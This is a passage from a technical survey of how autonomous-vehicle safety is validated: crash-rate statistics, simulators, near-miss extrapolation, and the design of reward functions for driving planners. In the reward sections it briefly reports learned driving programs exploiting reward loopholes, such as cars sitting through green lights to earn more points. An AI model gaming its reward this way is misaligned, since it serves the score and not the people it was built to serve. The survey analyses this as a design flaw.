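Engineers can make simulated crashes possible by adding random noise to each driver's acceleration, or by adding a separate model of driver error. The crash rate then depends mainly on the noise or error model they added. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this point about noise in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, and they know of few traffic simulators whose driver models, fitted to recorded traffic, give crash rates of even the right order of magnitude.

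### How much traffic a check requires

The direct check is to count. If drivers fail to slow with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*. After n encounters without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that p is below about

3 / n

For the gap example's threshold of 0.005, that gives the 600 encounters mentioned in the previous section. A single failure among them would raise the upper bound from 0.005 to about 0.008. The threshold of 0.005 came from a collision cost of 10,000. If the cost were 10 million, the threshold would be 0.000005, and the engineer would need about 600,000 encounters. At a junction with 60 encounters an hour, recording them would take 10,000 hours instead of 10.

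The same arithmetic works for miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive a million miles without a crash to show that it does better. If fatal crashes happen once in 100 million miles, it would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this kind of calculation well known. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conclusion that it could take hundreds of millions of test miles to demonstrate that a car matches human safety.

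Manufacturers do a similar calculation under ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, to evaluate the *residual risk* that remains after all safety measures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. The acceptance criterion is that the system brakes needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Engineers then convert this criterion into a validation target, such as a distance to drive. If human drivers had one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, the rule of three would require 6 million kilometres without needless braking.

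The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that their rate stays constant. A software update that changes how the car brakes could therefore invalidate the evidence from the distance already driven. For more highly automated systems, the required distance becomes impractical to drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this distance and found that all of them had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace testing on real roads.

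### A simulated roundabout with realistic crashes

Another approach is to build a traffic model in which drivers crash, then compare its crashes with police records. Yan, Zou and colleagues did this in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*. Their 2023 simulator, NeuralNDE, models a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has one of the highest crash rates in Michigan. They used roadside sensors that tracked every vehicle 2.5 times a second and captured crashes as well as ordinary driving.

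A neural network takes the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 vehicles and produces a probability distribution over their next positions. The simulator draws one set of positions from it, advances by 0.4 seconds and repeats. On its own, the network reproduces ordinary driving well, but the simulated vehicles can crash far too often because the training data contain too few dangerous moments.

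Yan and colleagues therefore added a *conflict critic*, which checks whether any vehicles would overlap after the next step. If they would, the critic either lets the crash happen, with a certain probability, or passes the movements to a *safety mapping network*, which changes them to avoid the collision. The network learned from a physical rule in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other with a force along each vehicle's heading. In the team's tests, it lowered the simulated crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

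The team set the critic's acceptance probability by trial. After each batch of simulations, it calculated

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

and ran the simulator again until the two rates agreed. It then adjusted the probability for each type of crash. If the overall acceptance probability were 1%, for example, and sideswipes made up 60% of simulated crashes but only 30% of real ones, the critic would accept sideswipes with a probability of 0.5%.

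| Measure | Real roundabout | NeuralNDE | Did the team tune it to match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million vehicle-kilometres | 121 | 125 | Yes |
| Mix of crash types | Police reports, 2016–20 | Close match | Yes |
| Severity of crashes | Police reports, 2016–20 | Close match | No |
| Near misses | Roadside recordings | Close match | No |

The first two rows show that the tuning worked, but they are not evidence that the model can predict crashes. Severity and near misses are better evidence of that, although they come from the same roundabout as the training data. The team estimated severity from each vehicle's change of speed in the crash. For near misses, it compared distances under 10 metres and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. The simulated distributions of speed, distance and yielding behaviour were also much closer to the recordings than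 those from the SUMO simulator.

A model can have the correct crash rate for the whole roundabout and still give a planner the wrong crash probability in a particular situation. The critic accepts every crash of a given type with the same probability, whether a driver has pulled out in front of a fast car or a slow one. Crashes could be too common in one case and too rare in the other while the overall rate stays correct.

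NeuralNDE also covers very few places. The team modelled a second roundabout, in Aachen, but checked only ordinary driving there. They then joined a roundabout to a four-way stop to show that the method could extend to a network, but that test used traffic from the SUMO simulator in place of real traffic. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around a self-driving car, which the model doesn't account for.

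### The tails of ordinary driving

Chen and colleagues tried to get the crash rate right without tuning it, by finding a better distribution for the noise. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, as a mean ŷ and a standard deviation γ. The normalised residual r measures how far the actual acceleration y was from the forecast:

r = (y − ŷ) / γ

They found that the share of residuals larger than s, in either direction, closely follows a formula that they call the *shifted power law*:

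share = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here a is a positive scale and k is a negative number. Extreme accelerations are more common when k is further from zero. At the first highD motorway site, the fitted values for acceleration along the road were a = 2.21 and k = −0.223. With these values, about 0.5% of residuals fall beyond five standard deviations, compared with about 0.00006% under a normal distribution.

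The team compared the formula with three standard distributions on recordings from Germany, the United States, China and elsewhere. The Laplace and Student's t distributions both have longer tails than the normal distribution. For each distribution, the table shows the observed share of residuals beyond five standard deviations divided by the predicted share. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. Each range spans the averages for different groups of recordings.

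| Distribution | Observed share ÷ predicted share |
|---|---|
| Normal | 44,000–99,000 |
| Laplace | 12–27 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 3.5–8 |
| Shifted power law | 0.67–1.06 |

The normal distribution is clearly wrong for these residuals. It is less certain that the distribution with parameters a and k is better than the other two, because the team fitted a and k to each set of recordings but held the width of the other distributions fixed. For acceleration along the road in highD, the Laplace distribution matched the whole range of residuals better, even though it underestimated the extremes.

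Some of the long tail also comes from the neural network rather than the drivers. In any distribution, at most 4% of values can lie five or more standard deviations from the mean. But the values of a and k fitted to recordings of Toyota Corollas using adaptive cruise control imply that 21% of residuals lie beyond five standard deviations, so the network's means or standard deviations must have been badly wrong for those cars. Tracking errors can lengthen the tail too, as in the Waymo recordings discussed earlier.

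The "uniform" in the paper's title refers to the formula, whose parameters vary across the recordings, with a ranging from 0.11 to 82 and k from −0.015 to −0.81. When Chen and colleagues fixed a at 5, the average k, excluding poor fits, was almost the same for human drivers (−0.210) and automated vehicles (−0.209). But seven of the nine automated-driving datasets come from cars with adaptive cruise control or similar assistance, so they provide little evidence about fully self-driving cars.

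In the crash simulation, drivers modelled on highD had no crashes in 35.3 million miles when the noise was normally distributed. With shifted power law noise, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles. The real-world figure is about 2, and the team hadn't adjusted the model to match it. But the paper's test statistic implies that the simulated rate is based on only about four crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The comparison is also between German motorway driving and American crash statistics.

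Using noise to represent mistakes has a more basic problem. The simulation draws a new residual independently every 0.2 seconds. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds misses ten steps in a row, and such draws will almost never reproduce that.

### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers often use them to estimate crash rates. One measure used to identify near misses is *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. For crossing paths, a suitable measure is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

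*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions. An engineer chooses a threshold, such as a post-encroachment time of one second, and keeps only the encounters below it. For most distributions, if the threshold is extreme enough, the share of these near misses that go at least y seconds further is approximately

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is a scale and ξ determines the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β). This is the *generalised Pareto distribution*, and the shifted power law is the same formula with ξ = −k and β = −ak. The theory justifies it only for extremes, whereas Chen and colleagues apply it to all residuals.

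Suppose an engineer records 10,000 merges, and 200 of them have post-encroachment times under one second. If zero means a crash, the engineer needs the share of near misses that go a full second beyond the threshold. With β at 0.2 seconds, the answer depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Estimated chance of a crash per merge |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None |
| −0.1 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,900 |

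With 200 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07. If the estimate is zero, the data are compatible with both −0.1 and 0.1, which imply crash rates that differ by a factor of almost 18.

More data would narrow that range, but extrapolation can still fail when crashes and near misses have different causes. Most drivers who merge with little room are watching the other car and will brake if they have to. Suppose one driver in 10,000 isn't looking at all. Such drivers would account for about one of the 10,000 merges and hardly change the fitted curve, even though they may cause most of the crashes. The curve would then describe how little room attentive drivers will accept when they merge.

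The measures also have limits. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision. A post-encroachment time of zero doesn't always mean a crash. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated roundabout tests, two vehicles covered the same conflict point at overlapping times in 57 of 222 runs without touching. Recordings that capture positions every 0.4 seconds, like those from Ann Arbor, are coarse for measuring times under a second.

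An engineer can test an extrapolation by comparing it with recorded crashes at the same site. This comparison is important because a model can match ordinary driving well and still need a large correction to its crash rate, as NeuralNDE's neural network did.

### Estimating a self-driving car's crash rate

Once a traffic model has a believable crash rate, engineers can put a self-driving system into it and count the system's crashes. Several of NeuralNDE's developers describe such a test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test runs in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has roundabouts, a main road and junctions with traffic lights.

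The simulated drivers follow an earlier model by members of the same team, with human error added. At each step, every vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a set time. A lapse can thus last as long as a real one and lead to dangerous cut-ins or running a red light. The team adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. As with NeuralNDE, the tuning accounts for much of this agreement. The researchers had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

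Because crashes occur only three times per million miles, simulating ordinary traffic would use almost all the computing time on uneventful driving. The team therefore applies importance sampling, mentioned earlier as an aid to a planner's search, to the behaviour of the surrounding traffic.

Suppose that one approaching driver in 1,000 fails to slow, and that a tenth of those cases end in a collision. The true rate is one collision in 10,000 encounters, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain none. Now suppose the simulator makes half of the drivers fail to slow. Among 1,000 encounters, there are about 500 failures and 50 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

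50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is the correct rate. Getting 50 collisions from ordinary simulation would take about 500,000 encounters.

In a longer drive, the weight is the product of these ratios over all the steps:

weight = Π P(u | s) / q(u | s)

Here P is the probability of the other vehicles' actions u in scene s under the normal traffic model, and q is their probability under the altered one. At each step, the simulator calculates how critical each nearby vehicle is. It multiplies the normal probability of each action the vehicle might take by the chance that the action would cause a crash, then adds up the results. The simulator alters the behaviour of only the most critical vehicle.

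The weights make the estimate correct for the traffic model, not for real traffic. If real drivers fail to slow 20 times as often as drivers in the model, the estimated collision rate in the example is 20 times too low, however many simulations the team runs. Importance sampling can't find crashes that have zero probability in the traffic model. The simulator also uses a model of human driving to estimate which actions would cause a crash, so it won't make a situation more common if people handle it easily but the system under test has trouble with it.

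Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. They gave it the true positions of all road users, so perception errors could not cause crashes. Over about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this figure.

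The gap is so large that the traffic model's accuracy hardly affects the conclusion. Even if the model overestimated the danger tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as people do. If a car's crash rate were close to the human rate, a twofold error could reverse the conclusion.

The simulation also exposed specific faults in Autoware. When it had the right of way in a roundabout, it didn't slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that the other car would keep going. This is an error in a transition model, and a count of crashes might have missed it because there was no collision.

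The assessment includes a separate test of 14 basic skills, modelled on a driving test. For each skill, the team generated between 33 and 99 cases of varying difficulty and ran each one three times. To set the difficulty of a cut-in, for example, the team compared the braking needed to avoid a crash with how hard people had braked in 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2. Autoware failed a skill if it had a single collision, and it passed six of the 14. It hit no pedestrians in 150 runs at marked crossings, but it hit one in 78 of the 99 runs without a marked crossing.

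These skills cover the collision types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor. Passing tests of these skills wouldn't establish a crash rate, because the team chose the test cases to cover a range of difficulty rather than to match how often each case occurs.

The team also ran a small part of this test on the real track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5. The car faced a dummy vehicle turning left across its path in five cases and a dummy child crossing the road in another five, and it avoided a collision in all ten. Even if these cases had been a random sample of such encounters, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

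## How can the reward values be checked?

An engineer can check a transition model against recordings of what drivers did next, but those recordings don't contain the values in a reward function, such as how bad a collision is compared with a second of delay. For example, video can show that a driver waited four seconds for a gap, but not how much the driver minded waiting or how risky the gap looked.

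No single person can say whether the reward values are right, because many groups have a stake in them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, include passengers, ride-hailing companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among these groups. They add that the weight each group deserves may vary from place to place. They found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits these groups' interests.

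Engineers can compare a reward with four kinds of evidence. People can judge which of two drives is better. Crash statistics show how much risk society accepts from human drivers. Traffic law forbids some manoeuvres and sets penalties for them, although Knox and colleagues point out that fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit. Careful drivers trade time for safety when they wait for a larger gap, and their choices imply an exchange rate between the two. Any of these can reveal a bad reward, but none is enough to define a complete one.

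### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a total reward. A POMDP planner maximises the same kind of total by searching, so the checks apply to it too. The papers included all the team could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to automated driving. The team reconstructed the reward function in detail for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers.

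| Check | What the engineer looks for | What Knox and colleagues found in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives instead of for what results | In 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | In 7 of the 9 rewards they could score |
| Indifference point | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of the 9 stricter than a drunk teenager's estimated crash rate |
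| Learnable loophole | A bad habit that earns a high score | No disastrous cases; one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcome | Something people care about that earns and costs nothing | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | One outcome counted twice, such as damage under both "collision" and "repairs" | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Values adjusted until the program drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
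| Incomplete description | No stated reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rule | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed. Failing one of the others is a warning.

*Reward shaping* adds points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, steering straight or keeping away from other cars. Programs learn faster with these hints because arrivals and crashes are too rare to give much guidance. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped rewards, and none was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

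One kind of shaping does have that guarantee. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. If Φ is zero once a trip is over, these additions cancel out over the whole trip, except for the potential at the start. Suppose Φ is the number of kilometres completed and γ is 1. The car earns a point for each kilometre and loses all of them when the trip ends, whether it arrives or crashes. The points guide the learning without paying the car for half a trip that ends in a crash.

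The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Staying parked is clearly better, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. A clear example is the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. It adds one point per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a 1-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues calculated a score of 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Another of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where scoring the crash higher is less alarming.

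### Kilometres per collision

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still accept far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before it would score better parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, the *indifference point* is the value of p for which

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

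Suppose a 10-kilometre trip scores 100 if it succeeds, −200 if the car crashes halfway, and 0 if the car stays parked. Then

0 = 100p − 200(1 − p)

and p is 2/3. The car makes two successful trips for every crash, so it drives 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 kilometres per collision. A car that crashes any less often than that scores better on the road than parked.

At the rate of three crashes per million miles given earlier, drivers in Michigan cover about 540,000 kilometres between crashes. To require the same of the car, the engineer would have to score a crash at about −5.4 million instead of −200. The result also depends on trip length. With the original scores, a car that makes 1-kilometre trips could crash every 2.5 kilometres, because a fixed reward for arriving allows more risk per kilometre on short trips.

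None of the nine rewards in the 2021 study required a lower crash rate than that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The team estimated the drunk driver's rate by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37, an earlier estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. The strictest reward came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system that learned to drive from tree search. It broke even at 1.02 kilometres per collision, which is about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. (The paper's appendix prints a crash score of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which leaves out the effect of speed. The 1.02 kilometres follows from the correct score, about −2,342.)

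The comparison is rough because the rewards penalise any collision, while the human figures cover only police-reported ones. That difference can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

Researchers chose mild penalties because a program that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is large enough, its best option is not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that two programs whose only reward was −1 for a collision ended up almost stationary. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

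A planner that searches with a ready-made transition model doesn't have to learn by crashing, so it has less need for a mild collision penalty. A heavy penalty can still cause problems if the planner also uses a neural network to estimate the value of a situation, because the true value changes abruptly close to a crash. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), Cai and Hsu addressed this by having the planner learn the collision risk and the value of ordinary driving separately, then combine them.

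### The reward in a published POMDP planner

Danesh, Cai and Hsu (2022), in *LEADER*, describe a POMDP planner for dense city traffic that learns which intentions of other road users to sample more often. They tested it in simulated copies of real places, including the Magic Roundabout in Swindon, England. Its reward is the sum of three terms, calculated every third of a second:

- for a collision at speed v, in metres per second: −20(v² + 0.5)
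- for speeding up or slowing down: −0.1
- for driving below the top speed: (v − v_max) / v_max

A stationary car loses one point per step, or three per second, whatever the top speed. The collision penalty divided by three is therefore the number of seconds a car would have to wait to lose as many points as it would in a collision.

| Speed at impact | Collision penalty | Equivalent time standing still |
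|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 30 | 10 seconds |
| 3 m/s | 190 | 63 seconds |
| 6 m/s | 730 | 4 minutes |

Squaring the speed makes sense because the energy of an impact also grows with the square of speed. But v is the ego vehicle's own speed, and the penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a truck. The penalty for driving into a pedestrian at walking pace is no larger than the penalty for a ten-second wait.

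The acceptable level of risk under this reward depends on the car's top speed. The paper doesn't state one, so this example uses 6 m/s, the top speed in Cai and Hsu's 2021 planner. Suppose the car is travelling at 4 m/s and can either carry on or stand still for five seconds. Over that time, the penalty is 5 points for carrying on and 15 for standing still. The penalty for a collision at 4 m/s is 330 points. Carrying on scores better whenever the chance of a collision is below 10/330, or about 3%. The planner in the gap example went only if that chance was below 0.05%.

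The 2021 reward multiplies the speed term by 4 and the collision term by 50. With the same time step, a planner using this reward would take a 0.24% chance of a collision to avoid the same wait. Both planners are for crowded traffic and they have two designers in common, but the risks they would take differ by a factor of about 12.

The comparison with a parked car gives a less stable answer for LEADER, because the reward contains only penalties and the score for staying parked depends on how long the run lasts. A 120-metre trip at a steady 4 m/s with ten small changes of speed scores −31, and a crash that ends the trip halfway scores −345.5. Standing still for a minute scores −180, so driving and parking have the same expected score at one collision every 190 metres. Standing still for two minutes, the time limit in the LeTS-Drive tests, scores −360, which is worse than the crash.

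These totals leave out discounting, which can reverse the order again. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, standing still forever loses only 50 points, and the crash scores lower. The appendix that defines LEADER's reward gives no discount factor.

Danesh and colleagues report that LEADER had fewer collisions in simulation than the other planners they tested. This is evidence for its sampling method, but not for the number 20 in its collision penalty.

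### Rewards since 2021

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the rewards they examined add up their terms. Nine leave out comfort, none includes fuel or other running costs, and none changes with the driving context. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues. Abouelazm and colleagues object that engineers can't realistically search for every loophole by hand in traffic this complex, and suggest starting from software that generates dangerous scenarios automatically.

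Several newer rewards still fail the comparison with a parked car. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with a reward that gives 100 points for a completed route and subtracts 1 for a collision, which also ends the run. A crash halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. The team kept the penalty small so that the planner wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. A crash halfway also forfeits the points for the rest of the route, so it scores 51 points less than arriving. But if the only alternative is to stand still, driving off scores higher even when a crash halfway is certain.

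CaRL's reward also closes a loophole in an older one, which gave the car points at every step for matching a target speed. The target at a red light was zero, so some cars learned to sit through the green light and collect more points at the next red. With CaRL's reward, a car can collect at most 100 points, and it has to move to get them.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated road users earn 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for a collision, but can continue after it. One that hits a car and then arrives scores 0.25, more than one that never sets off. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Without its step-by-step terms for speed, progress and comfort, that reward averages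 zero when the car hits a pedestrian once every 1.1 trips. The reward doesn't require safe driving, though a car trained with it may still drive safely if another part of the system limits its risk.

Reward shaping is also still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists infrequent rewards among the persistent problems in about 100 papers that use CARLA, and shaping is the usual remedy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that shaping works but can change which drives score best. For example, combining points for staying near the lane centre with points for safety can leave a car stuck behind slow traffic. In *Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026), a 3.2-second stretch of driving scores −5 if it contains a collision or a clear departure from the road.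 Otherwise, the car earns points for progress, but fewer if it is badly placed in its lane, gives an uncomfortable ride or comes too close to a collision.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) provides the best argument for shaping. It reports that its program learned to drive safely in simulation even with the collision penalty set to zero, because the shaped terms signaled danger in advance. But a planner that has to weigh a small chance of a collision against a delay needs a penalty for the collision itself.

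The choice of reward affects how often cars crash. In one set of simulations from *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding risk terms to the reward cut the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5%. With rates that high, though, many of the remaining crashes may be due to incomplete learning rather than the reward.

### Learning the values from recorded driving

An engineer can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer the reward values from recordings of people driving instead of choosing them. The engineer first chooses features of a drive, such as its duration and the number of times the driver brakes hard. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ · f, and the engineer looks for weights θ that would explain the recorded driving.

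The *maximum-entropy* version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that people choose high-scoring drives more often than low-scoring ones, but not every time. In its simplest form, the probability of a drive τ is

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Σ exp(θ · f(τ'))

where the sum covers all the drives τ' that the person could have made. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. For each weight, the slope of the log-likelihood is the average of that feature in the recordings minus its average under the model. If people take 40 seconds on average and the model's drivers take 35, the fit makes lost time less costly. It stops when all the averages match.

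Chance makes this harder, because a driver who enters a gap doesn't choose whether the other car brakes. The transition model has to supply the chance of a collision, c. Suppose entering a gap saves 5 seconds. When c is 1 in 100,000, 90% of drivers go, and when it is 1 in 10,000, half of them go. If w is the value of a second and C is the cost of a collision, the model sets the logarithm of the odds of going equal to 5w − cC. The two observations give

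5w − 0.00001C = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

5w − 0.0001C = 0

so C is about 24,400 and w is about 0.49. To these drivers, avoiding a collision is worth 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.

But the recordings contain only the drivers' choices. If the transition model makes every collision ten times too likely, the same choices imply a collision penalty of only 5,000 seconds. The two errors cancel out as long as the planner uses the same transition model. If an engineer later corrects the transition model but keeps the learned reward, the car accepts ten times as much risk as the drivers did. If the transition model contains no crashes, as with the IDM, c is always zero and the recordings can't determine C. Drivers also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk.

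Even with a perfect transition model, many rewards explain the same behaviour, which statisticians call an *identifiability* problem. A reward of zero for everything makes all drives equally good, so it is consistent with any choice by an optimal driver. Doubling every weight leaves the best drives unchanged, and in the maximum-entropy model it has the same effect as making drivers less random. Adding a potential-based shaping term doesn't change the best policy either.

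The ambiguity matters when the self-driving car differs from the drivers in the recordings. Drivers who keep two seconds behind the car ahead may be avoiding a collision or may dislike being close to other cars, and the same tracks can fit both explanations. A self-driving car that reacts half a second faster than a person can safely follow more closely if people only want to avoid collisions, but it should keep the two-second gap if they dislike being close. Recordings from more varied situations can rule out some of the rewards that fit.

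Average human driving is also a doubtful standard for safety. The method treats mistakes as choices, so a driver who brakes late because they were looking at a phone appears to care little about collisions. Widespread speeding looks like a preference for speed over the law. An engineer could use only recordings of careful drivers, but choosing them requires a definition of careful driving, and the method was meant to supply much of that definition.

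Knox and colleagues add that the engineer usually still has to choose the features, and that nobody can fully test a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They recommend applying the same eight checks to learned rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the method needs a lot of computation and varied recordings, and that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres.

A validator can also infer reward values from a car's behaviour. *Ethics2vec* (2025) compares ten control laws by the accident risk each allows to arrive on time. The most aggressive allow a large increase in accident risk for a small reduction in the chance of being late. The example is very simple, because accident risk depends only on speed, but the approach could help a regulator assess a planner whose reward the manufacturer won't disclose.

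### Asking people, and pricing injuries

People can also state their preferences directly. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) reports a Stanford user study in which participants answered questions at important moments about what a simulated car should do, such as whether to slow down or overtake. Each answer was used to update the estimate of that person's reward, and participants later rated how well the car had adapted to them.

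Surveys work best for choices that people can picture, such as how firmly to brake. Few people can say whether saving five seconds justifies a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000. The people surveyed may also not be the ones at risk, since a passenger gains from a quick merge that may endanger a cyclist. Knox and colleagues warn that passengers' own reports are biased, and suggest checking whether passengers use the service again.

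Another approach is to express every outcome in money, so the terms need no separate weights. Governments already do this for risks to life. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a *value of statistical life* of $11.6 million, which converts small reductions in the risk of death into dollars. Knox and colleagues propose a driving reward measured in money but know of none in use.

Reward values are easier to judge when converted to money. In the gap example, the reward subtracts 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, the collision penalty is equivalent to about $56. If one collision in 1,000 is fatal and preventing a death is worth $11.6 million, the risk of death alone justifies a penalty of $11,600 per collision, or about 2.1 million points. With that penalty, the planner should go only if fewer than one driver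 in 42,000 fails to slow, instead of one in 200. Including injuries and repairs would lower that threshold further.

The result depends on two assumptions, the $20 and the one in 1,000. A single total in dollars also doesn't show who gains and who bears the risk, and some outcomes are hard to price. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both cover the same average distance, but the team much prefers the one that cancels. The harm to a passenger dropped halfway depends on the reason for the trip, and the car usually has no information about that.

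### Ranked rules and trade-off curves

An engineer can avoid assigning a reward value to collisions by limiting their probability instead. The planner rejects any manoeuvre with a collision risk above, say, one in a million, and chooses the best of the rest. Danesh and colleagues cite a POMDP method of this kind but consider it impractical for large problems, because it requires a lot of computing in advance. Choosing the limit still requires a judgement about acceptable risk. The planner also needs a way to choose among manoeuvres when they all exceed the limit.

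*Lexicographic ordering* ranks the goals instead. The planner compares manoeuvres on the most important goal and uses the next one only to break ties. If collision risk ranked first, following this rule strictly would keep the car parked, because even the smallest reduction in risk would outweigh any delay. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system by Li and Czarnecki that therefore gives each of four goals a threshold that counts as good enough. Abouelazm and colleagues object that engineers must set these thresholds by hand, and that a strict order can't treat two goals as equally important.

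May Mobility's planner also puts avoiding collisions first. Its threshold is the boundary between futures it classifies as plausible and those it doesn't.

A *rulebook* allows a looser order, in which some pairs of rules are left unranked. The planner looks for the drive that breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount. For example, the car can cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van blocking its lane, because avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane. Abouelazm and colleagues favour this approach and report that planners have used it successfully with only a few critical rules. But a ranking alone doesn't determine whether a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the top rule is worse than certainly breaking a lower one, a choice that probabilistic planners face constantly.

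Engineers can also choose the weights at the end. They run the planner with many different weights and plot the collision rate against the average delay, much as Sunberg and Kochenderfer did with their penalty λ. Suppose one setting adds 10 seconds to each trip and prevents one collision in 100,000 trips. Preventing each collision then adds a million seconds of delay in total, or about 280 hours. People without technical training can discuss whether preventing a collision justifies that much delay, whereas they could hardly discuss the right value of λ.

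A reward model can let passengers control only part of the trade-off between objectives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates terms for personal preferences, such as comfort and speed, from core terms for collisions and leaving the road.

The main weakness of such a curve is that its collision rates come from simulation. If the simulated drivers never crash into each other, or yield more often than real ones, the fast settings look safer than they are. People who use the curve to choose a setting will then accept more risk than they intended.

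## How does a wrong model lead to an unsafe manoeuvre?

An error in a planner's model becomes dangerous when it changes which manoeuvre scores best. For example, the car cuts into gaps that are too small if the model contains no reckless drivers, and drives too fast past a parked van if the model contains no hidden pedestrians. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where an engineer can give the planner one model of traffic and make the simulated road users follow another.

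### Drivers outside the planner's range

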